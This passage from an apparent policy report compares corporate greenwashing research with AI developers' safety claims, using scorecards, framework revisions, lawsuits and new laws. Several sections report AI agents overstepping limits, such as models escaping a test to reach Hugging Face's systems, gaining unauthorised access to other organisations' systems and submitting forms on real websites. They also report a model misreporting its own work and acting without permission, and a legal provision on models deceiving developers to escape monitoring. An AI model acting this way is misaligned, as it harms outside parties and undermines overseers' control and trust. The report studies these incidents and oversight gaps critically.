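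The rivals mostly improved in the area that the proposal covered, usually by starting voluntary initiatives rather than by reducing the "concerns" that KLD also records, which include breaches of environmental rules. A company can therefore improve its score by copying a rival's recycling programme while still breaking pollution law. This suggests that companies copy the most visible parts of a rival's behaviour first, though it doesn't prove greenwashing.

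The main estimate depends on only 135 votes. The comparison included any result within about 16 percentage points of a majority, so some votes were not very close, and chance doesn't decide a vote of 65 to 35. Reassuringly, the result held when Cao and colleagues halved this range.

It is less certain why companies copy their rivals than that they do. Competitors' share prices did worse when a company's proposal passed than when one failed. In the working paper, Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that competitors imitate the company without much information. In the journal version of *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, they instead describe the copying as a strategic response to a competitive threat, because prices fell more for rivals that would find it harder to catch up.

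### Does greenwashing itself spread?

A few studies measure greenwashing directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Peer effects of ESG greenwashing within board networks*, found that it spreads between companies that share a director. The effect was stronger among larger companies, under overconfident chief executives, and where law enforcement was lax. Greenwashing companies at first had higher share returns and cheaper debt, but the market's response later became negative. Directors who helped spread the practice had higher pay and longer tenure.

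Greenwashing could spread more effectively through shared directors than through published reports, because a director knows which claims a company got away with and what those claims earned. Chen and colleagues argue that companies do more than mimic each other's ESG reports, and describe more sophisticated strategies. Companies that share directors may also have been alike already, since directors who tolerate exaggeration will tend to join boards that tolerate it too. Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out.

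*Contagious greenwashing investment* (2024) looks for copying among ESG mutual funds in the same family. Copying is hard to identify there because the funds share senior managers and a marketing department, so several funds may adopt the same language because one person told them to.

Zhang, Zhang and Yang found in *A Study on the Industry Peer Effect of Corporate ESG Greenwashing Behavior* that greenwashing spread within industries among Chinese listed industrial companies from 2012 to 2022. Non-leading companies imitated the greenwashing of their industry's leaders. The researchers explain this imitation as a way to reduce both the risk of deciding to greenwash and the moral discomfort of doing so.

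### Who copies whom?

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of environmental disclosure rather than greenwashing. In *Intra-industry peer effect in corporate environmental information disclosure*, Hu, Hao and Yu (2022) scored the environmental reporting of 477 listed Chinese companies in heavily polluting industries from 2015 to 2019, on a scale from 0 to 26. When the average score of a company's industry peers was one point higher, the company's own score the next year was 0.26 points higher.

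They then divided the companies by size and by return on assets, a measure of profitability. The table shows how much a company's score changed for each one-point difference in each peer group's previous score.

| Company | Peers | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | +0.23 |
| Large | Small | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Small | Large | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Small | Small | +0.19 (not significant) |
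| More profitable | More profitable | +0.18 |
| More profitable | Less profitable | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Less profitable | More profitable | +0.27 |
| Less profitable | Less profitable | −0.01 (not significant) |

Companies in general seem to copy the profitable ones, consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding about industry leaders. The results for size are less clear. Hu and colleagues conclude that small companies don't copy, but the estimate for small companies copying each other is nearly as large as the one for large companies, though less precise. Companies listed for less than five years responded about twice as strongly to their peers as older ones, as we would expect if newcomers copy because they are unsure what to publish.

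As with the cement makers, some of this apparent copying may be companies responding to the same pressure. Hu and colleagues accounted for lasting differences between companies, but their model doesn't appear to account for changes that affected every company in a given year. If Chinese regulators were pushing all polluters to disclose more, each company's score would rise after its peers' scores had risen, whether or not anyone copied. The link was also stronger in provinces whose governments talked more about the environment. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence that pressure leads companies to copy, but the same pattern would appear if companies were responding to the government and ignoring each other.

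Applying the Chinese estimates elsewhere is risky because government campaigns reach many Chinese companies at once, and a company unsure what officials want has good reason to imitate one that officials seem to like. Private companies have this incentive as well as state-controlled ones, and Hu and colleagues found the link in both. The general finding that companies respond to their rivals probably holds outside China, because Cao and colleagues found it in the United States with a much better method. But the size of the effect and the pattern of who follows whom may differ between countries.

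### Words or actions?

Companies copy their rivals' actions as well as their claims, so greenwashing doesn't necessarily grow as claims spread. Asgharian, Dzieliński and colleagues (2023), in *Green links*, studied how changes in carbon intensity spread between companies and found a causal effect among competitors. They saw a similar pattern between customers and suppliers, but industry trends seemed to explain it, so the common-shock problem arises in practice. Companies with a large market share responded less to their peers, which again suggests that leaders set the pattern.

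Tomar's study of American industrial facilities also suggests that companies copy their rivals. The facilities cut their emissions once they could see each other's figures. In a summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), Tomar reports that differences in emissions between facilities in the same industry shrank by 20 to 31 percent after the figures were published. Facilities could have converged without copying if the dirtiest ones had the cheapest cuts to make, but that cost difference alone wouldn't explain why they made the cuts when they did.

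What companies copy may depend on what they can see. The American programme published emissions, so managers could compare them. Where companies publish mostly slogans and pledges, as UBS's competitors did when the bank compared itself with them, managers will compare those instead.

A rival's good example can also reduce greenwashing. *How Do Green Benchmarks Drive Broad Reductions in Corporate Greenwashing* (2026) examines a Chinese government scheme that certifies "green factories". After some companies won certification, greenwashing fell among uncertified companies in the same industry and area, relative to similar companies elsewhere. The effect was larger where environmental regulation was weaker. Local officials may have promoted the scheme and inspected other factories more closely at the same time, which would produce the same result without imitation.

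### What happens after a rival is exposed?

After journalists catch one company greenwashing, customers may become suspicious of the whole industry, in which case its rivals may tone down their claims or publish better evidence. But if customers abandon only the guilty company, its rivals may advertise their own green credentials more heavily to win them over.

*Social Networks and Corporate Environmental Policy* (2024) offers some relevant evidence, though about environmental policy rather than claims. It found that companies tend to imitate poor environmental behaviour at companies to which their directors have social ties, unless that behaviour is seriously punished. When it is, the connected companies tend to correct their own policies. The study also uses directors' deaths, which break ties between companies for reasons unrelated to the environment. A greenwasher that is exposed but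 not punished could therefore do more harm than one nobody notices, because it shows other companies that the practice is safe.

Pressure on one company can also make others more open. *Responding to public and private politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) found that companies were more likely to disclose their climate strategies after shareholders filed resolutions against others in their industry. Other oil companies also disclosed more after the Exxon Valdez spill, though companies can disclose more without exaggerating less.

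Zhang and Yang (2024), in *机构投资者绿色关注与企业“漂绿”行为*, come closer to measuring exaggeration. They used records of investors' visits to Chinese listed companies from 2012 to 2022. Companies greenwashed more when institutional investors paid attention to environmental issues, which Zhang and Yang blame on short-sighted investors and managers who responded only superficially. But that attention also deterred greenwashing within the industry. Their finding concerns scrutiny in general, so we can't infer from it what follows a particular scandal.

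Effects on rivals also make it harder to measure how an accusation affects the accused company. *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that companies accused by activist groups of misleading climate claims then cut their direct emissions, relative to the size of the business, by 8 to 9 percent compared with similar companies in the same industry. The true effect is larger than this estimate if those other companies also cut their emissions for fear of being accused next, and smaller if they made less effort because the activists were busy elsewhere.

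The Volkswagen scandal would allow a more direct test. A researcher could count the environmental claims in other diesel carmakers' advertisements before and after September 2015, and compare the change with the change at carmakers that sold few diesels. On-road emissions tests could then show whether any claims that disappeared had been false.

### Does tougher competition increase greenwashing?

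Competition gives companies a reason to greenwash, because a company with thin profits may lose sales if it makes no environmental claims but be unable to afford a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues found that companies in highly competitive Chinese industries greenwashed to keep their market position. Jiang, Kang and Liang found that strong competition made Chinese companies more likely to pollute while giving to poverty relief, which fits the same explanation.

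Competitors can also restrain each other's environmental claims. A steelmaker knows what a furnace can do and will recognise an impossible emissions figure sooner than a journalist. It has a commercial motive to complain, and American law lets companies sue competitors for false advertising. This restraint should work best on precise claims and hardly at all on vague ones.

Ille's *Why do firms choose to greenwash* models an industry in which companies can imitate green behaviour without paying for it. Successful greenwashers earn more, which tempts others to join them, but the chance of detection rises as greenwashing spreads. These two effects can balance, so that greenwashers and honest companies coexist. Tougher competition strengthens the temptation but need not push every company into greenwashing, because the risk of detection also grows.

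The evidence on copying doesn't settle the question either. Cao and colleagues found that companies with more similar products copied each other more, but Asgharian and colleagues found that changes in carbon intensity spread most in concentrated industries, where a few companies dominate. Both could be right, because a company with three large rivals can watch each of them closely. But companies that copy each other closely may all be honest, so we can't infer much about the amount of greenwashing from a strong peer effect. A better test would follow companies' claims and emissions after a sudden change in competition, such as a tariff cut that exposed some industries to cheap imports but not others.

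## Do frontier AI developers' safety claims outrun their conduct?

The causes of greenwashing can help explain AI developers' behavior only if developers also make themselves look better than they are, and there is some evidence that they do. Four of the largest have weakened public safety promises, and developers' own accounts of changes to their promises tend not to mention where they weakened them. But nobody has compared developers' claims with their conduct as precisely as Kim and Lyon compared utilities' reported emission cuts with their fuel records, so we don't know how wide the gap usually is.

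### Who would count as safety-washing?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is safety-washing if it claims to act more safely than it does. This can be true of a fairly careful developer, and it isn't true of a reckless one that makes no safety claims.

Delmas and Burbano sorted companies by their performance and communication. We can try the same with AI developers, taking a published safety framework as a sign that a developer communicates about safety. This policy sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches certain thresholds. For performance, the broadest measure is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade nine developers from A to F.

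| Developer | Full safety framework published | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− |
| xAI | Yes | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Mistral | No | F |

Only xAI has both a framework and a failing grade, so it comes closest to Delmas and Burbano's greenwashing firm. DeepSeek and Mistral look more like silent brown firms. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leaders play down the risks of advanced AI, which is a different fault from exaggerating how well the company controls those risks.

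This sorting is crude. Safety frameworks are one of the six areas the experts grade, so publishing one may improve a developer's grade even if it changes nothing else. A yes-or-no measure also ignores how much each developer claims. Anthropic got the best grade, but it calls itself an AI safety company, so the gap between its image and its conduct could still be wider than Mistral's.

### The missing register

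Researchers who study greenwashing can often find out how much a company pollutes. AI safety has no comparable measure, partly because the disasters that developers promise to prevent are rare. Suppose one developer runs a 1 percent risk of a serious accident each year and another runs a 5 percent risk. There is about a 74 percent chance that neither will have had an accident after five years, in which case outsiders could not tell from the accident records which developer was safer.

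Developers also define danger differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, finds that safety frameworks vary in their thresholds, in how often developers test their models, and in what developers promise to do if a model is dangerous. An update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), says that many thresholds are implicit and do not rest on measurable evidence of harm. Two developers could therefore each truthfully say that their model stayed below their own threshold, even if one model would have crossed the other developer's threshold.

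Outside auditors could fill part of this gap if developers let them see internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices. For now, researchers mostly have to score what the companies publish.

### Three scorecards

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangers and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13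 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, not that the company broke the commitment. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private.

The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for steps towards a commitment even if the company's other conduct contradicted that commitment. This makes their scores a poor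 measure of safety-washing, since a safety-washing company would also take such steps.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 items of information about their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It may have fallen partly because the researchers changed the items and added companies, including low-scoring ones. But most of the companies they had scored before also did worse, with OpenAI losing 14 points and Meta 29.

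This index measures disclosure, much of which has little to do with safety. A developer can gain points by describing its training data or energy use. A developer that openly described poor safeguards could also outscore a careful but secretive one. Yu and colleagues' greenwashing score has a similar problem with polluters that publish everything.

OpenAI came first on the White House commitments but second to last among the six companies that the transparency index has covered since 2023. The two projects share researchers and a similar method, so the contrast probably reflects what the researchers counted and when. University researchers led both projects. One of these researchers, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the transparency scores were final, and had no further part in the index.

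The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to measuring conduct. Seven experts graded the nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a company survey. The indicators cover harms AI is already causing and how companies govern themselves, although ten of the 37 concern information sharing. The highest grade for existential safety, which concerns the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, was a D+.

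The reviewers also judged that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI conflicted with the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This is the most direct finding of safety-washing in any of the three scorecards, but it rests on expert judgement, not measurement. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary safety is failing.

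A low grade doesn't show that a company misled anyone, because the standard is demanding. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, wants proof that developers can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). A developer that openly admitted to a risk of one in a thousand would still fail that test.

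### Do developers follow their own safety frameworks?

Outsiders can compare a developer's conduct with its safety framework, but most studies of frameworks assess only the text. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 12 percent for risk culture based on what its framework said. A developer could raise such a score by writing a better policy, even if its staff didn't follow it.

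*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Of these, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If these are counted as changes, the share falls to just under half.

Zhu then checked what developers had said about their revisions, leaving out xAI, which published no account of its changes. Readers of these accounts could have identified only 36 percent of the changes. For another 34 percent, the developer mentioned the general kind of commitment but not how it had changed, and for the remaining 30 percent it mentioned neither. Developers failed to identify 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings.

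Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but it made one threshold harder to check. That threshold concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the new version mentions only "historical rates".

Zhu designed the coding rules and was the only human to apply them, with help from several versions of Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, whose framework was in the study. The coders disagreed mainly about whether an announcement was clear or vague, so the finding that developers said nothing about 30 percent of the changes is more reliable than the finding that they failed to identify 64 percent. A developer can also loosen its policy and still behave as carefully as before, so the study shows a gap between policies and announcements rather than between policies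 and conduct.

Disputes over particular models come closer to testing conduct. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for "High" cybersecurity capability, so it treated the model as its first at that level and said it was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had left out one required set, the safeguards against a model working against its developers' intentions.

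OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards were needed only in narrower circumstances. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). In July, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put these safeguards in place, this time for large-scale use inside the company (Fortune, 2026).

If the Midas Project is right, this was clear safety-washing, because OpenAI said it had done something it had not fully done. But OpenAI's wording is also consistent with its own account, in which case it kept a promise that outsiders could reasonably misunderstand. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that developers tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Because the group looks for violations, its cases don't show how often developers keep their commitments.

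### A weakened promise and a cancelled release

Anthropic had pledged to pause if its models approached certain danger thresholds, whatever its competitors did. It loosened this pledge in the first half of 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some of the four companies now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that voluntary safety is eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

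Zhu notes that Anthropic explained at length why it had made the main change, which loosened its unilateral commitments. But Anthropic did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this revision, the largest. Of the 86 significant changes Zhu found in it, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 were additions.

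Anthropic changed its promise rather than secretly breaking it. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive, so withdrawing it before then resembles postponing a net-zero target as the deadline approaches. The company keeps any trust the original promise earned. The change may have narrowed the gap between Anthropic's claims and its conduct, because the company now promises less. A study that measured only that gap would then record an improvement, even if the models were no safer.

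OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the view that developers' safety claims outrun their conduct. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and it was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

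OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also tended more to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

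Giving up a finished model costs a firm much more than publishing a policy, so it is stronger evidence of a commitment to safety. But OpenAI had some commercial reason to give the model up, because few customers want an assistant that misreports its work. OpenAI also kept developing stronger models, and said it would work on the safety of future ones, which it expects to be even more capable. The case shows that safety tests can stop a release, but not that OpenAI would accept a long delay while a competitor pulled ahead.

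An earlier decision looks more like keeping a specific promise. In August, OpenAI said that an upcoming model called Astra had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. According to Fortune (2026), the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, and said that improving its security standards had taken "substantial engineering work". Here a threshold led the company to accept a delay and extra work, as a safety framework is supposed to ensure, although outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the threshold and the response.

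### Bad news, published late

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a greenwashing firm publishes its successes and hides its failures. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published embarrassing failures. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

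In September, OpenAI published the first cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By 16 October it had disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) had described less serious behaviour, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies.

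Many of these disclosures came long after the events. OpenAI called two of the incidents it published in October "critical", but it did not discover them until months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic took about eight months to report an incident from January 2026. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the relevant ones, which staff found in August while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluation group, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

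Anthropic's delay seems to have come from ignorance rather than concealment. Lyon and Maxwell's model allows for this, because a manager can withhold only the failures he knows about. But a developer's knowledge depends partly on how hard it chooses to look. Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's announcement, and a developer that never searched would have nothing to report and would look safer than either company. Developers therefore can't be ranked by the number of incidents they publish. Counts of greenwashing incidents have a similar problem, because they partly reflect how closely journalists look.

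We also don't know how the published cases compare with the rest. Parekh (2026) quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Most of these episodes may be trivial, but the companies choose which ones to publish, and Anthropic's October report did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request. This makes it hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's judgement that the real-world impact was "minimal".

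### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may be able to compare a developer's claims with its internal records. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. They modeled the suit on New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

These are allegations, and even proof of harm would not show safety-washing, because a company can honestly but wrongly believe its product is safe. The most useful evidence would be internal test results or complaints that contradicted what OpenAI was telling parents at the time. The FTC made a similar comparison between Volkswagen's advertisements and its cars' emissions.

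Even then, the result would apply only to some of OpenAI's safety claims. The lawsuits concern harm to people who use a chatbot, whereas safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A developer could mislead people about one kind of harm and be candid about the other.

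## Which drivers of greenwashing are present among frontier AI developers?

The lawsuits against OpenAI may show whether its claims matched its internal records, but they won't explain why a developer would exaggerate. Research on greenwashing suggests several possible reasons. Evidence that these apply to frontier AI developers has to come from case studies, because so few companies train the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute grades only nine, and a regression of nine companies' behaviour on nine drivers would fit perfectly whatever the real causes were.

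The table lists a verdict for each driver. "Clear" means the condition exists and seems to have affected what at least one developer said or promised. "Partial" means it exists in a weaker form, or its effect on claims is only plausible. "Unknown" means there is too little evidence either way. The last row covers pressure against greenwashing.

| Driver | Counterpart among AI developers | Verdict |
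|---|---|---|
| Weak rules | New laws ban misleading safety claims, but fines in California and New York are small | Partial |
| Little scrutiny | Outsiders rarely see the records behind a claim | Clear |
| Investors | They have funded both cautious and careless developers | Unknown |
| Customers | They can test a model's reliability but not its catastrophic risks | Unknown |
| Rivals | Developers publish similar policies and loosen promises that rivals don't match | Clear |
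| Need for permits | No American permit depends on a good AI safety record | Absent |
| Hope of avoiding regulation | Developers make voluntary promises while governments consider binding rules | Partial |
| Distant promises | Duties begin at future capability levels that developers measure themselves | Partial |
| Causes inside the company | Some former staff describe pressure to put products first | Partial |
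| Reasons to say less | Frank statements about risk can become evidence in court | Partial |

### New laws with small fines

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days.

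The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws cover more than the American advertising rules that Delmas and Burbano described in 2011, which did not apply to a company's claims about its overall record.

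The fines are a weak deterrent, though. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, greenwashing stops completely only when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. If a misleading safety claim were worth $10 million to a developer and the chance of getting caught were 50 percent, the fine would have to be at least $20 million to stop it.

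An analysis for the California State Assembly lists several amendments that softened SB 53. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption protects honest mistakes, but several internal causes of greenwashing, such as optimism and poor communication between departments, lead firms to make misleading claims in good faith.

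Both states also let each developer write the framework it must obey. A developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less, so the laws could make frameworks vaguer without making models safer. Within months of the Californian law taking effect, Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause. The timing is only weak evidence that the law was the cause, because other developers had also weakened their promises and Anthropic gave a different reason.

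The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining them. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. In 2025 most large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act specifically penalises developers for giving the Commission misleading information, which is different from misleading the public.

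American enforcement has begun quickly. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says some of the allegations concern "deceptive safety claims". The same month, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, before the law was in force (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). By contrast, the FTC once went nine years without a case about environmental claims. If courts impose large penalties or order developers to change their practices, the low fines will matter less.

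### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the next day. The companies agreed on dates only in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, with xAI's parent company SpaceX in its place:

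| What each company promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team made up of its own staff | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

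These deadlines are much easier to check than a net-zero target for 2050, but a company can meet most of them without making a model safer. The companies set no date for completing the audits, so a company can keep its promise to hire an auditor even if the auditor never finishes. The list also doesn't include publishing the results. As with voluntary assurance of sustainability reports, a company could gain credibility without changing much.

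Part of the accord also repeats older promises. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) already included "internal and external security testing" before release. Five of the six signatories, all but xAI, had joined those commitments in 2023. If the accord's outside auditors end up examining a whole company, that would go further than outside tests of a model.

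The developers describe their motives differently. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the White House that companies needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. His statement is compatible with both sincerity and safety-washing, because a company can gain public confidence by being safe or by looking safe.

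### Who can check a claim?

AI developers attract plenty of attention, but few outsiders can see the evidence behind their claims. The Californian and New York laws require each developer to publish its framework and a report on each new model. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in the report. They choose what to include in the summary and may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the kind of details removed and keep the full version for five years.

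State officials receive more information than the public does. Every three months, large developers must normally send officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from models the developers use internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Both are exempt from public-records requests. The states will publish annual summaries of incidents but won't name companies, so a journalist who suspects a developer of hiding an accident can't use these summaries to prove it.

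Developers may not have to report many accidents. California legislators narrowed some kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm, so losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported injured when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems in July, so whether a developer must report a similar case could depend on how it interprets the deception rule. Developers would then still largely choose whether to publish such cases, as firms do in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

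The outside audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would free the public from relying on companies "grading their own homework". A proposed second version of New York's law would require independent audits and have the state license the auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). For now, prosecutors have the strongest access to companies' information. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). But prosecutors usually investigate after something has gone wrong, and they can't examine every claim.

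Outsiders' limited access to information already seems to affect what developers tell the public. Developers failed to point out most of the significant changes that Zhu found in their safety frameworks, and a reader could discover those changes only by comparing long documents line by line. Test results and security records are harder to check than the frameworks, which are public, so the temptation to leave things out should be stronger there.

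### Do investors pay for safety claims?

Some investors do want safety. Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In 2024, Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion without a product, promising to build only safe and extremely capable AI. But its co-founder Ilya Sutskever was one of the world's best-known AI researchers, so investors may have been paying for talent. xAI has raised billions of dollars too, and it got an F for safety from the Future of Life Institute.

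These cases show that developers can raise money whether they have a safety mission or a poor safety record. They can't show whether a safety claim brings in extra money, as signing the PRI seems to have done for American funds, because there aren't hundreds of similar AI developers to compare and each one's value depends heavily on how capable its models are.

Cartellier and colleagues' model predicts that firms will greenwash when real improvement costs much more than talk. That condition plausibly holds in AI, because delaying a leading AI model is far more expensive than publishing a policy. But the economic model applies only if investors care about safety, and there is little evidence of how much they do.

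Selling shares to the public may make developers more candid. In an amended registration for a share offering, filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which campaign groups brought against five developers. American investors can sue a company if such a filing leaves out something important, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger.

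The company may be less frank elsewhere than in the filing. Researchers can compare what it tells investors there, under threat of a lawsuit, with what it tells customers on its website. The comparison is imperfect because lawyers often include remote risks in filings to protect the company.

An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster would want to inspect the developer's safeguards before setting a price. If the largest risks are uninsurable, developers will escape one of the few commercial checks on their claims.

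### Do customers ask for evidence?

A business that buys an AI model cares whether the model gives correct answers, protects confidential data and follows instructions. The buyer can test much of this and write the rest into a contract, so false claims about these qualities should be risky for the developer.

Business customers, however, have little reason to pay for better safeguards against catastrophic risk or to investigate a developer's reassuring claims about it. A bank, for example, can't test whether the model behind its chatbot would help somebody make a biological weapon, and if it did, most of the victims would have nothing to do with the bank. A carmaker may need accurate emissions data from its steel suppliers for its own climate reports, but few companies have to report the catastrophic risks of the AI they use.

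*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers another kind of customer, companies that download a model and build on it. They rely partly on its model card, the developer's description of the model. The paper accepts that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively, and it recommends outside audits and checks by the platforms that distribute models. This is an argument about incentives, and the paper does not measure how often model cards mislead.

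A useful study would collect business contracts and tenders for AI services and count how many require evidence about catastrophic risks. If almost none do, the main audience for safety frameworks is probably governments, staff or the public, not customers. Consumers are even less able to test a model than businesses are. The state lawsuits over harm to children may show what parents believed about everyday safety, but not what they believed about the risks that frameworks cover.

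### How safety frameworks spread

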